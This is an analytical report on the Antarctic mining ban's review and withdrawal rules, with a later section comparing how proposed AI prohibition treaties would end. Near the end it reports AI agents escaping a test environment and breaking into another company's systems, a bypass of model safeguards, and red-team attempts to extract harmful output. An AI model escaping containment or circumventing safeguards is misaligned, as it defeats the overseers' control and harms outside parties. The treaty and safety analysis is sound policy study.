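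A state that left the Protocol would still be in the Antarctic Treaty, which the Protocol supplements but does not amend. If Japan left, for example, it would still have to keep its activities peaceful, give advance notice of its expeditions, and open its stations and any mine on land to inspection. It would also keep its obligations under the conventions on Antarctic marine life and seals. The Final Act of 1991, in *Protection of the Antarctic Environment*, records that the Protocol does not reduce those obligations.

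None of this bans mining. The Treaty's parties negotiated the Minerals Convention, so they would have trouble arguing that the Treaty had always prohibited mining. They could still object to a particular mine that disrupted scientific research.

Japan would also no longer be bound by the Protocol's rules on waste and impact assessment, because a state cannot withdraw from only part of the agreement. It could later rejoin, but it would have to accept Article 7 again because the Protocol does not allow reservations.

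A state that left would probably also keep its seat at the annual meeting, where it could use the blocking power Ferrada describes to stop the meeting from adopting binding measures against its mine.

#### Drilling without title

Leaving the Protocol would not give Japan ownership of the oil. Article IV of the Treaty would still prevent it from making a claim or using the mine to support one. As the Lowy Institute's *Is the security narrative itself a threat to Antarctic stability* points out, the Treaty also protects the legal status of existing claims. New Zealand could maintain that it owned the oil, and Japan could not give its company a right that a rival licensed by another departing state would have to respect. A bank would consider these risks before financing the rig.

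A claimant state that left could license mines under its own law, but other states would still dispute its claim to the territory. When Argentina ratified the Protocol in 1993, it declared that nothing in the text affected its rights in the region it claims. Chile and the United Kingdom claim parts of the same region.

A state that wanted its own title to Antarctic territory would have to leave the Treaty too. According to Daily Maverick's *Geopolitical legal iceberg* (2026), a Treaty party has no quick way to make a territorial claim without abandoning the Treaty, and leaving has its own two-year timeline.

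Experts disagree about how tempting it would be to leave. *Cold rush* quotes the polar law scholar Donald Rothwell, who thinks an American interest in mining or in staking a claim could be a reason to abandon the Treaty. It also reports the view of William Muntean, who headed Antarctic policy under President Biden. He thinks leaving a beneficial treaty in order to mine would make no sense, and he sees no American interest in becoming a claimant. Alan Hemmings told The Listener that he did not expect any country to leave entirely, but that people had to consider the possibility of an American exit.

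Muntean notes that, in practice, American operations in Antarctica rely on claimant states. The United States has used Christchurch as its base for reaching the continent since 1958, according to RNZ, so New Zealand could make a mine much harder to supply. But New Zealand's own research programme relies on American support, so closing the port would hurt that programme too.

The remaining Parties would have a legal reason to try to stop a state that left from mining. Article 13(2) of the Protocol requires each Party to make appropriate efforts to ensure that "no one" breaks the Protocol's rules. The Parties could forbid their companies to equip the state's rigs or insure its tankers. The same paragraph requires these efforts to be consistent with the UN Charter, so the Parties could not attack the rigs.

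#### Has the ban become customary law?

The other Parties could also argue that the mining ban has become customary international law, which would bind a state even after it left the Protocol. To show this, they would need evidence that states generally refrain from mining and do so because they believe the law requires it, not only because they signed a treaty.

There are similar arguments about the deep seabed. In April 2025 President Trump ordered his government to promote mining there, although under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea only the International Seabed Authority can license such mines beyond national waters. The United States is not a party to that convention. *UNCLOS Articles 137 and 139*, from UiT The Arctic University of Norway, explains that the convention cannot bind a non-party as a treaty, so any duty on the United States must come from customary international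 law.

The European Union and China have said that the order conflicts with customary international law, according to the International Law Association's *2025 executive order on seabed mining*. An analysis published by the Centre for International Law agrees, arguing that rules for a global common can bind states outside the treaty through custom. Antsygina (2026), in *Three Legal Constraints on U.S. Unilateral Deep-Sea Mining*, finds problems with treating common management of the seabed as custom. She looks for limits on the United States in the Authority's international legal status and in duties to cooperate and to show due regard for others.

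The Antarctic version of the argument has far fewer states behind it. The Protocol had 42 parties in 2022, while the law of the sea convention has 170. The 1997 Ottawa Convention banning anti-personnel landmines still has more than 160 parties, yet Practice Source's *Ukraine and the Future of the Ottawa Convention* says it is difficult to show that the landmine ban has become custom. Supporters of an Antarctic rule could reply that all 29 Consultative Parties, the states most active on the continent, accept the mining ban.

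The evidence of state practice for a customary ban is poor, however. Nobody has mined in Antarctica, but there has been little commercial reason to, so it is hard to tell obedience from lack of interest. Article 25(5)(b) also counts against a customary ban, because the right to leave would be of no use to a state that wanted to mine if custom still bound it afterward. The United States could add that it had opposed a permanent ban from the start, since a state that persistently objects to a customary rule while it is forming can escape it. Its opponents would answer that the United States led the reaffirmation of the ban in 2023.

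The customary-law argument would therefore probably fail against a state that had left lawfully, though it might still worry investors. A state that was party to the law of the sea convention would also have to deal with the convention's seabed rules if it mined offshore, but it is disputed how far those rules apply around a continent with no agreed owners.

### Does the clause hollow out the veto?

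Critics say the clause makes the requirement of 26 ratifications weaker than it looks. If a state refuses to ratify an amendment, another country can still withdraw and mine, with fewer controls than the amendment would have imposed. Daily Maverick lists the "controversial walk-out clause" among the ways the ban could end.

This is a serious objection when between one and six of the 26 states oppose mining. If seven oppose it, a conference cannot adopt a change, so no state gains the right to leave. The clause weakens an isolated state's veto much more than it weakens the ban, because it applies only after at least 20 of the 26 have voted for mining. A ban that one government upheld against 20 others might not last long anyway, and without a lawful exit, the frustrated states might break it.

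The argument for the withdrawal clause is that doubtful governments would not have accepted an indefinite ban without it. The House committee statement says the United States made the clause a condition of signing. All 26 states then ratified the text with the clause in it.

That evidence is good for the United States but weak for the other 25 states, most of which had been ready to accept the April draft without an exit. It also doesn't show how small a concession would have been enough. The United States dropped its demand for a free exit in less than a month, under pressure from allies and environmental groups, and might have accepted less than it got. But if it had not joined, the Protocol could not have entered into force.

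## Has the procedure been tested, and what has kept the ban in place?

Nobody has tried the review procedure in Article 25 of the Protocol, because it cannot be used until January 2048. The Consultative Parties could have lifted the ban by unanimous amendment at any time since 1998, but they have not. The remaining evidence is indirect, and the closest precedent is a similar review clause in the Antarctic Treaty, which has been available since 1991.

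### The Treaty's own review clause

Article XII(2) of the Treaty allows any Consultative Party to request a review conference once the Treaty has been in force for 30 years, a period that ended on 23 June 1991. The Protocol's negotiators evidently modelled their own clause on this one but made it harder to use.

| | Review of the Treaty, Article XII(2) | Review of the Protocol, Article 25 |
|---|---|---|
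| Available from | June 1991 | January 2048 |
| Votes needed for adoption | A majority of the parties represented, including a majority of the Consultative Parties | A majority of the Parties, including three-quarters of the 26 |
| Ratifications needed | All Consultative Parties | Three-quarters of the Consultative Parties, including all 26 |
| Wait before a state can give notice to leave | 2 years | 3 years |
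| Notice period | 2 years | 2 years |

If all 58 parties to the Treaty attended a conference today, 30 of them could adopt a change, as long as at least 15 of the 30 were Consultative Parties. A single Consultative Party could block the change by not ratifying it, but if it were still not in force after two years, every party would have the right to leave. A bare majority can therefore create a right to leave the Treaty, whereas creating one under the Protocol takes 20 of the 26.

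There is no record of anyone requesting a Treaty conference. A request would go to the US government, which reports on the Treaty's status at each annual meeting. The Antarctic Treaty Secretariat's summary of the 2023 report lists Costa Rica and San Marino as new parties and includes no mention of a request. A conference of several dozen governments would also be widely known.

No government has requested a review of the Treaty in the thirty-five years that one has been available, which is fair evidence that governments do not rush to use a review clause as soon as it opens. It is weaker evidence of how they would treat the mining ban, because the Treaty does not block any profitable business and so nobody has had a commercial reason to reopen it. A state that left the Treaty would lose its seat at the annual meeting and the protection that Article IV gives its position on territorial claims.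 It might still be bound by the mining ban, since the Protocol is a separate agreement.

### Promises to keep the ban

In the 2016 resolution, which MercoPress (2016) credits to an American initiative, the Consultative Parties committed to "retain and continue to implement" the ban. They repeated the commitment in declarations in Prague in 2019 and Paris in 2021.

The fullest version is Resolution 3, which the parties adopted in Helsinki in 2023. The United States proposed it together with 23 of the other 28 Consultative Parties. Brazil, China, Ecuador, Russia and South Africa did not co-sponsor it. Any of them could have blocked it by objecting, but none did. Daily Maverick suggested that some governments had merely declined to object.

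In the 2023 resolution, governments promise to "continue to implement" the ban, but the word "retain" has been dropped. A lawyer could argue that the new wording is weaker, because a government can implement a ban faithfully until the day it votes to lift it. But governments also reaffirm their commitment to Article 7 in the resolution, and the record of the discussion shows no one trying to weaken the promise.

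At the same meeting the parties adopted the Helsinki Declaration, which is mainly about climate change. Its last paragraph reaffirms the ban and says that the ban covers fossil fuel extraction. The Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition (ASOC) predicted in its *ATCM 2023 closing press release* (2023) that the declaration as a whole would have "limited practical consequences".

Neither text is binding, but both may have some legal effect. Shibata, a legal scholar at Kobe University, argues that non-binding resolutions adopted by consensus count as practice through which international law develops. Such practice could help a tribunal interpret Article 7, but it would not stop a government from requesting a review in 2048. Neither text mentions prospecting, the activity actually in dispute.

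The two most recent meetings added little. The *Host Country Communique* (2025) from Italy's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists implementation of the Protocol among the main subjects discussed in Milan. The 2026 Hiroshima communiqué from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs notes the Protocol's 35th anniversary but does not mention the mining ban. The statement on the same meeting from New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade does not mention the ban either. Little can be inferred from these omissions, since communiqués are short and nobody had proposed changing the ban.

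### The Russian surveys

The nearest thing to a test of the ban is a dispute over the *Akademik Alexander Karpinsky*, a ship belonging to Rosgeo, Russia's state-owned mineral exploration company. The ship, which carries out seismic surveys with towed airguns, has sailed to Antarctica through Cape Town since the ban took effect in 1998. Walters (2025), in *Westminster moves to counter Russian ‘mining’ in Antarctica after Daily Maverick probe*, put the area surveyed at about 4.5 million square kilometres, larger than the European Union. Daily Maverick counted at least six visits since 2011 to the part of the Weddell Sea that Britain claims.

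Rosgeo says the basins it surveyed have a potential of about 70 billion tons of oil and gas, or roughly 500 billion barrels, according to The Maritime Executive's *UK's Parliament Probes Russian Oil Exploration in Antarctica*. That would be about 15 years of world oil consumption, but geologists infer potential from the thickness and shape of rock layers, and only drilling can show whether the layers contain oil. Companies count oil as a reserve only if they could extract it at a profit. Daily Maverick places the 70 billion tons in East Antarctica. The ship's findings in the Weddell Sea are unknown outside Russia because Rosgeo's subsidiary stopped publishing regular expedition reports after protests in Cape Town.

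Rosgeo told Daily Maverick in 2021 that the work was scientific research, which Article 7 allows. South Africa, whose port the ship uses, agrees. This defence has some merit. German-led researchers recently used data from the *Karpinsky* to help explain the origin of an underwater plateau, although the ship collected that data in 1994, before the ban.

The subsidiary's own reports make the defence harder to accept. Its 2022 report, as Walters quotes it, said one objective was to build an information base for forecasting Antarctica's "mineral resource potential". Its 2017 report called the work geopolitical and said it would guarantee Russia a full part in any future development of Antarctic minerals. Both descriptions come close to the Minerals Convention's definition of prospecting. Alan Hemmings told Walters that Russia was "manifestly" prospecting and had violated the Protocol.

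The British government disagreed. Jane Rumble, who runs polar affairs at the Foreign Office, told a parliamentary inquiry in May 2024 that there was no evidence of a breach of the Treaty, and that Russia had given assurances at several annual meetings. Walters found only one such assurance in the meeting records, from 2002. Russia may have given others orally, since the meetings are closed.

The Environmental Audit Committee was less trusting, and its *The UK and the Antarctic environment* (2025) concluded that the nature and intent of the surveys "cast doubt on compliance" with the ban. But in its announcement, reposted by Battle Updates, the committee said only that the surveys would endanger the environment "if substantiated", so it did not claim to have proved that prospecting took place. It asked for full disclosure of Rosgeo's data, which is sensible because a survey whose results stay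 secret looks more like prospecting than one whose results anyone can use.

The United States put the ship under energy sanctions in February 2024. Walters takes this as an admission that the voyages were not purely scientific. But Washington's stated reason was to constrain Russia's future energy and mining projects abroad, and a government can pursue that aim without deciding that anyone has broken the Protocol. No government has publicly started the compulsory dispute procedure against Russia.

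The dispute has tested Article 7's exception for research but reveals little about Article 25. A government interested in Antarctic oil has found it easier to call its surveys science than to ask for a change in the law. According to the 2017 report, the work would secure Russia's participation in development "from designing the mechanisms for regulating such activities" onwards. That sounds more like preparing to negotiate a mining regime than planning to ignore the ban.

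### A meeting that cannot agree

The annual meetings have struggled to agree on matters much less contentious than oil. China and Russia have blocked special protection for the emperor penguin since 2022, and proposals failed again in Milan and Hiroshima. The parties did not agree on a tourism framework at Kochi in 2024, according to Down To Earth's *No framework to regulate tourism in Antarctica*, and were still working on one two years later. In Milan they put off setting a timetable for new liability talks until as late as 2030. According to Daily Maverick's *Antarctic diplomacy in plain English* (2025), the American delegation doubted that another liability decision was worth the meeting's time, since it would be the fifth and the existing annex was still not in force.

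This deadlock mostly protects the mining ban. Because the ban already exists, a single refusal to ratify a change leaves it in place, whereas protecting the penguin requires a new rule, which a single objection can block. A body that cannot agree on penguins is also unlikely to agree on drilling licences and royalties.

The commission that manages Southern Ocean fisheries had a rule that spread the krill catch over several areas, but unlike the mining ban, the rule had an end date. China and Russia opposed a conservation measure at the 2024 talks, and the krill rule lapsed. Walters reports that a record catch in whale-feeding areas followed, which led the commission to close the season early for the first time. If the mining ban had to be renewed every few years, the same two governments could have ended it by blocking renewal.

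Deadlock also prevents the parties from fixing flaws in the rules. They would need consensus to define "scientific research" more tightly, and Russia would have an obvious reason to object. A government that has spent years failing to get its way by consensus may also put more value on being able to withdraw.

### Four explanations for the ban's survival

The Protocol has been in force for 28 years, and nobody has mined in Antarctica. The difficulty of amending the Protocol is one possible reason. Others are that mining would be unprofitable, that governments want to keep their territorial disputes quiet, and that they care about the environment. Each of these would have produced the same result so far, so we can't tell from that result alone which of them prevented mining.

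#### Mining would not pay

If Antarctic oil cost $150 a barrel to produce and sold for $80 (the numbers are invented), no company would drill even if drilling were legal, and the ban would look perfectly effective. The ban would begin to matter only when the price passed $150.

Antarctica seems to have been in this position for decades. From 1977 to 1998 the only international restraint on mining was voluntary, and nobody mined then either. The Russian government does not appear to have expected this to change soon. A draft of its 2002 assurance, obtained by Daily Maverick, said that use of Antarctica's mineral wealth might come only in the "indefinitely remote future".

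Mining in Antarctica would be expensive. Thick ice covers nearly all of the continent, there are no commercial ports, and offshore rigs would be exposed to icebergs and limited to a short season, so only a world-class deposit would be worth mining.

Weak commercial demand is the best supported of the four explanations for why the ban has lasted so far, but this explanation has two weaknesses. First, the ban itself may help keep demand weak, because companies do not look for deposits they may not extract, and banks do not lend against oil that nobody can own. Second, a state can pay for things that a company would not. Rosgeo carried out its surveys under government contracts, for reasons its subsidiary openly called geopolitical.

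#### The rules are too hard to change

There is good evidence that the amendment rules would stop most attempts to lift the ban. Measures that need approval from every government in a large group tend to stall, even when no government strongly objects. The parties adopted a measure on tourism in 2004 and another on landing passengers from ships in 2009. By the 2023 meeting, neither had taken effect, and at least a dozen governments had not approved the 2009 measure.

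No government is known to have wanted to lift the ban and given up because of Article 25, so there is no public evidence that the rules have stopped anyone. It might still have happened, because an official who decides that an amendment is hopeless has no reason to announce it.

National laws are another barrier to mining. The U.S. Code's *Antarctic Mineral Resources Protection* prohibits Antarctic mineral activities separately from the Protocol. Even if all 26 states ratified an end to the ban, Congress would have to change that law before an American company could drill.

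#### Nobody wants to reopen the claims

Daily Maverick points out that even a request for a review after 2048 could cause tension because of the seven territorial claims. The unused review clause in the Treaty fits this explanation well. Mining was not at stake there, so the high cost of mining cannot explain why nobody asked for a conference. A wish to leave the claims alone could explain it, but so could satisfaction with the Treaty.

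Rumble's stated reason for British caution about the *Karpinsky* was a lack of evidence, and that is enough to explain it. Britain might also have wanted to avoid a formal complaint about surveys in the Weddell Sea because it would draw attention to waters that Britain, Argentina and Chile all claim.

The Minerals Convention is the main problem for this account, because claimants and non-claimants were willing to negotiate it and managed to finish it.

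#### Governments care about the environment

Environmental concern clearly helped to create the ban, as the defeat of the Minerals Convention showed. Its effect since then is harder to judge, because countries give up little by promising not to extract oil that nobody can profitably extract. Russia, for example, joined in the 2023 reaffirmation a year after its surveyors reported on mineral potential.

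Governments have done worse when protection would place a burden on them. Nine Consultative Parties, including China, India, Japan and the United States, had still not approved the liability annex by the Milan meeting. A government's commitment can also change after an election. The United States led the 2023 reaffirmation, but two years later, under a new president, its delegation brought no papers to Milan and opposed updating the manual on cleaning up old waste because it was "already burdensome".

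#### What would tell them apart

The discovery of a large deposit worth mining would help distinguish between these explanations. If cost has been the main obstacle, governments would soon ask for a review or look for a way out. If the rules matter most, governments would press for a change and might even vote on one, but the law would stay the same. If concern about sovereignty matters most, claimants would try to keep the subject off the agenda. If the environmental commitment is real, governments would turn down the money. Until such a discovery, the evidence shows at most that governments have never had a strong economic reason to break the ban.

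### Secure or vulnerable?

People who study the ban disagree about how safe it is, partly because they disagree about what could go wrong. Those who think it is safe are mostly thinking of repeal. They can point to the 26 ratifications, the need for a mining regime and the repeated reaffirmations. An American embassy official told Daily Maverick that unanimous support for the 2023 resolution showed how strong the global commitment was. William Muntean thinks leaving the Treaty to mine would make no sense, which is a different reason for confidence.

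Those who think the ban is vulnerable worry about other ways it could be undermined. Hemmings is concerned that prospecting presented as science will weaken the ban without any vote. The geographer Klaus Dodds warned the British inquiry that the Russian data collection might be prospecting. Daily Maverick's *Battleground Antarctica* reports that he also explained the Russian view that state-funded research need not lead to exploitation. Critics also worry about the right of conditional withdrawal, which remains despite reaffirmations of the ban.

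Both groups can be right, because repeal looks very unlikely on present evidence and the research exception is already under strain. A state could learn a lot about Antarctic oil without triggering the safeguards in Article 25, and it would then know more than everyone else at a review conference.

Hemmings and Patrick Flamm have proposed closing some of these gaps before 2048 by having the annual meeting adopt a binding measure that permanently rules out oil and gas extraction. Other minerals would stay under the existing ban. This would avoid the review conference and its exit clause, but the measure would need consensus and then approval from every Consultative Party, a process that has held up the tourism measure since 2004. It also could not be strictly permanent, because the same governments could agree to replace it.

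## How do proposed AI prohibitions say they would end?

Proposed AI prohibitions contain detailed rules on what to ban and how to catch cheats, but much less on how a ban would end. Finke (2026) suggests in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that early authors naturally concentrated on the restrictions. Researchers and campaigners, rather than governments, wrote the main drafts, so the exit terms are what supporters of a ban would ask for before any bargaining.

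### What the drafts would ban

Three of the proposals are complete treaty texts. The earliest is *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* by Miotti (2023). The second, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, published the third in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). This draft shares much of its wording with the book's draft but puts different governments in charge.

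All three treaties would limit the computing used to train an AI model to 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual arithmetic calculations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that much.

The treaties would also ban superintelligence itself, however little computing power it took to build. The two 2025 drafts define it as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Miotti's treaty would ban human-level AI as well.

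Governments could raise a compute limit in steps. Finke points out that raising it far enough would amount to ending the agreement, which is true of the agreement Finke has in mind because it has only a compute limit. The three treaty drafts also ban superintelligence, and that ban would remain even if the limit rose a thousandfold.

Finke recommends exit terms without drafting a full treaty. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is a one-sentence call for a prohibition, with two conditions for lifting it.

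None of these authors appears to have used the Antarctic rules as a model. Miotti drew on the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues cite arms-control agreements and the Outer Space Treaty on amendment, review and withdrawal. Finke surveyed agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change, and found none that set specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. The survey did not include the Madrid Protocol, which sets a specific condition for ending its mining ban.

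| | Miotti | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues | Finke | Statement on Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is banned | AI above 10^24 FLOP; human-level AI and superintelligence | Training above 10^24 FLOP; superintelligence | Training above 10^24 FLOP; superintelligence | Training above a limit to be agreed | Superintelligence |
| Who can raise the compute limit | A future agency, with no voting rule | A majority of a 15-member council | A technical body, subject to a US or Chinese veto | The parties, on conditions a new organisation proposes | No compute limit |
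| Who can end the whole ban | Silent | All parties | The United States and China together | Nobody needs to act, because it expires | Silent |
| Evidence required | "Compelling evidence" of safety, for the compute limit only | No standard | No standard in the articles | To be written during the ban | Scientific consensus and public support |
| Review or expiry | Review every year | Review every 3 years | Review every 3 years | Expiry after 5 years, with a possible 2-year extension | Silent |
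| Must a successor regime be in force? | No | No | No | No | No |
| Notice to withdraw | 6 months | 12 months, and surrender of AI chips | 12 months, and surrender of AI chips | 4 months | Does not apply |

### Who could lift the ban

Under Miotti's draft, an international agency could lift the compute limit if it had compelling evidence that "they are able to safely build and deploy" human-level AI and superintelligence. The treaty would only commit the parties to negotiate in good faith about creating this agency, and it has no rules on who would run the agency or how it would vote. "They" seems to mean the agency, which would also do research on powerful AI, so the agency might have to judge its own ability to build a superintelligence safely.

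Even a favourable judgment would end only the compute limit. The separate ban on human-level AI and superintelligence has no exit clause, and the draft has no amendment procedure. The parties could still end the ban by agreement under the general law of treaties. The preamble would support doing so, since it envisages creating such AI once the international community is confident it can control it.

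The If Anyone Builds It draft puts a 15-member Executive Council in charge of the compute limit. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each have a seat, and other states are elected to the remaining ten. If the Council cannot reach consensus within 24 hours on a change its technical staff have proposed, a majority of the members present and voting decides. The quorum is ten, so six votes could be enough to raise the limit for the whole world, and neither the United States nor China could veto the change.

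Exempting one kind of training, such as medical AI, would be harder because it needs the support of two-thirds of the Council. This looks like an oversight, and the drafters describe themselves as "not well-versed in international law". Opponents of a large increase could argue that it fundamentally revises the treaty and so requires an amendment.

An amendment needs the support of a third of the parties to be considered and the acceptance of all of them to pass. But if the Council recommends the amendment, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. An opponent would then have to act before the deadline, whereas any of the 26 states with a veto over changes to the Antarctic mining ban can block a change by doing nothing.

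Scher and colleagues limit the Executive Council to the United States and China, though it could admit others later. An amendment takes effect once every Council member agrees. Other parties can recommend amendments and attend review conferences, but they have no vote. The United States and China could therefore together end the ban for every country, and either could keep it in place by refusing.

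The argument for such a small Council is its flexibility, and Scher and colleagues expect the consensus rule to protect the agreement from short-term pressure to relax it. But the rule protects the agreement only while at least one of the two governments opposes relaxing it. Both have AI industries that would profit from ending the ban, and countries that would share the danger but little of the profit could not stop them.

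The rule for the compute limit is less clear. Article III says that the agreement's technical body "proposes" changes to technical definitions, while Article XIV says it "may change" them subject to the Council's veto. Under the second wording, the limit could rise if neither government objected.

MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, keeps these arrangements and adds that the Council might never grow beyond the two countries. The abstract of a conference version published under the same title that July (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) still describes a coalition led by the United States and China.

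### What evidence would be enough

Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions in their paper's introductory discussion, not in the treaty's fifteen articles. One condition is a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Another is an established consensus that alignment methods would work on superintelligence. The paper also mentions strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious AI development project under global monitoring. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

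The monitored project is the closest any of these proposals comes to the Antarctic requirement that a mining regime be in force before the ban ends. But it is only a suggestion outside the articles, so the United States and China could lift the AI ban without it.

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition "not lifted before" there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". These are minimum conditions, so meeting them would not oblige anyone to lift the prohibition. Consensus that superintelligence "will" be developed safely is also a stricter condition than consensus that it can be. Scientists could agree that it can be built safely and still doubt that the companies building it would take the necessary care.

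The signatories did not specify how to measure either condition. A survey of AI researchers might establish a scientific consensus, but the signatories did not say who would run it or what share of researchers would have to agree. Public buy-in might mean an opinion poll in one country or referendums in fifty. A public appeal can reasonably leave these questions open, but a treaty would need to settle them.

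Finke explains why better conditions are hard to write. A condition should track the real danger, and governments should be able to agree on whether it has been met, but these aims often conflict. In one test Finke describes, people spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When the challenge opened to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first test would have relaxed its limit too early, even though everyone could agree the system had passed.

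If the limit could instead rise only after a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the ban could cause an accident. A good safety record for today's systems would also be weak evidence that much more powerful ones are safe. A panel of experts could weigh such evidence, but governments might reject its judgment if, for example, they worried more about unemployment than about rogue AI.

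Finke therefore leaves the conditions for ending the compute limit to be settled while it is in force. A new organisation would propose them, and the parties would decide whether to accept them. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption.

### Whether the ban expires

All three treaty drafts require regular review conferences, but none gives the conference itself the power to end the ban. Miotti expects the yearly reviews to lower the compute limit, because better algorithms let developers build more capable systems with the same amount of computing. The two 2025 drafts have no end date, and the ban continues if their reviews, held every three years, produce no agreement.

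Finke's agreement would last five years. If the parties had not agreed by then on conditions for relaxing it, they could agree to extend it for another two years or let it end. So a government that wanted to resume large-scale training could apparently do so by rejecting both the conditions and the extension. Finke suggests that the consent of only some signatories might be enough to move to the next phase, but does not say which ones.

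A fixed term has other drawbacks, as Finke recognises. AI developers who expected the limit to expire could spend the five years preparing for a burst of training, and lobbyists would know exactly when to apply pressure. But governments may be more willing to sign an agreement with an end date, since their views on the risks and benefits of AI could change quickly.

Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, because nobody knows how hard alignment will be. They prefer an agreement that can last for decades and that leaders can end sooner if alignment proves easier. This is a good argument against letting the ban end too early by default, but it depends on both the United States and China being willing to end the ban once it is no longer needed.

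### Leaving the agreement

The three drafts and Finke all use a withdrawal clause familiar from arms control, which lets a state leave if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. Unlike under the Antarctic mining ban, the state does not have to wait until an attempt to change the treaty has failed.

Finke bases the four-month notice period for withdrawal on how quickly a country outside the agreement could catch up. Such a country might acquire enough chips for a training run at the limit and start building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If the notice period were much longer, the country might catch up before the members were free to respond. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause altogether if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

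The two 2025 drafts require 12 months' notice of withdrawal, partly to give other governments time to make sure that the departing state can't build dangerous AI. The departing state would have to surrender or permanently disable its chip-making equipment and every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which is about what a well-funded university laboratory might have. The remaining parties would still enforce the ban against the state after it left. If it tried to build superintelligence, they could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, use military force.

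This would be much harder to do to the United States or China than to a smaller country. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They suggest that the United States and China could agree to install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips, but they leave this out of their draft.

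The withdrawal article also does not suspend a departing state from the Executive Council. If the United States gave notice of withdrawal, the Council would have to approve who took control of American chips sent abroad, and the United States could presumably, during its last year as a member, veto any arrangement it disliked.

### How two halts ended in 2026

Two halts in the summer of 2026, both narrower than the proposed treaties, ended within weeks. One suspended access to finished models, and the other paused part of a single company's research.

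Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the closely related Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that the government cited a demonstrated bypass of the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. The government did not publish the directive. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable capabilities.

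The Commerce Department ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026). Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed the decision. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the bypass. It had also agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. The department that imposed the halt also decided when to end it, and there is no record that it published criteria for doing so beforehand.

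In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It reviewed each workload before allowing it to resume.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Fortune (2026) reported that by 18 August smaller-scale training was continuing, but the largest planned runs were still on hold. Many other workloads had to wait until OpenAI upgraded their computing environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August, citing the new safety and security requirements it had set for such training.

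OpenAI made these decisions itself, though it had a written policy to follow for Astra, a model with advanced hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's preparedness framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. A White House official said the company had informed the administration voluntarily, and there is no sign that it needed outside approval to restart. OpenAI had set the new requirements during the pause and had a financial interest in deciding that it had met them, although another breakout would also have hurt the company.

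In both cases, work resumed after the company dealt with a known weakness. Engineers can test whether a classifier blocks a particular trick, or whether an agent can still escape from a given test environment. They have no comparable test for whether a superintelligence would be safe, so these halts are a poor guide to how a general prohibition might end.

They are more relevant to pauses of individual training runs under a treaty. The If Anyone Builds It draft lets the international agency pause a run that shows worrying capabilities "until they deem it safe" to continue. The agency would decide when the run could resume, but the draft doesn't specify what the developer would have to show.

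Perez surveyed forty existing AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping AI systems, and none gave a complete account of when a stopped system could restart. During the Fable dispute, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

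## What would Antarctic rules do in an AI prohibition?

The Antarctic rules settle several questions that the AI drafts leave open, including what must be ready to replace a ban before it ends. But the negotiators in Madrid wrote them for minerals that nobody was ready to extract. Companies and governments already want frontier AI badly, and the technology changes much faster than mining does. Some of the rules would be more useful in an AI prohibition than they are in Antarctica, and others would do harm if copied unchanged.

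### How AI differs from Antarctic minerals

#### Commercial and military demand

Antarctic mining has no market, whereas AI is already a large industry. In a talk on a draft treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) compared AI with the chemicals that governments phased out to protect the ozone layer. The market for those chemicals was worth about $10 billion, while shares in the chip designer Nvidia alone were worth $4 trillion. Market size and share value aren't directly comparable, and Scher guessed that the AI industry was really about thirty times larger than the market for those chemicals.

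Armed forces also want AI, whereas the main thing a government could gain from Antarctic oil is money. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that states increasingly associate AI with survival and military advantage, and that none will hold back while a rival might secretly be pressing ahead.

Scher's partial answer is that a superintelligence its builders could not control would kill them along with everyone else, so a government that expected this would gain nothing by cheating. But a government that thought it could stay in control would expect to gain enormously. How hard an AI ban is to uphold therefore depends on what leaders believe about the danger, and those beliefs could change after an election or an impressive safety result.

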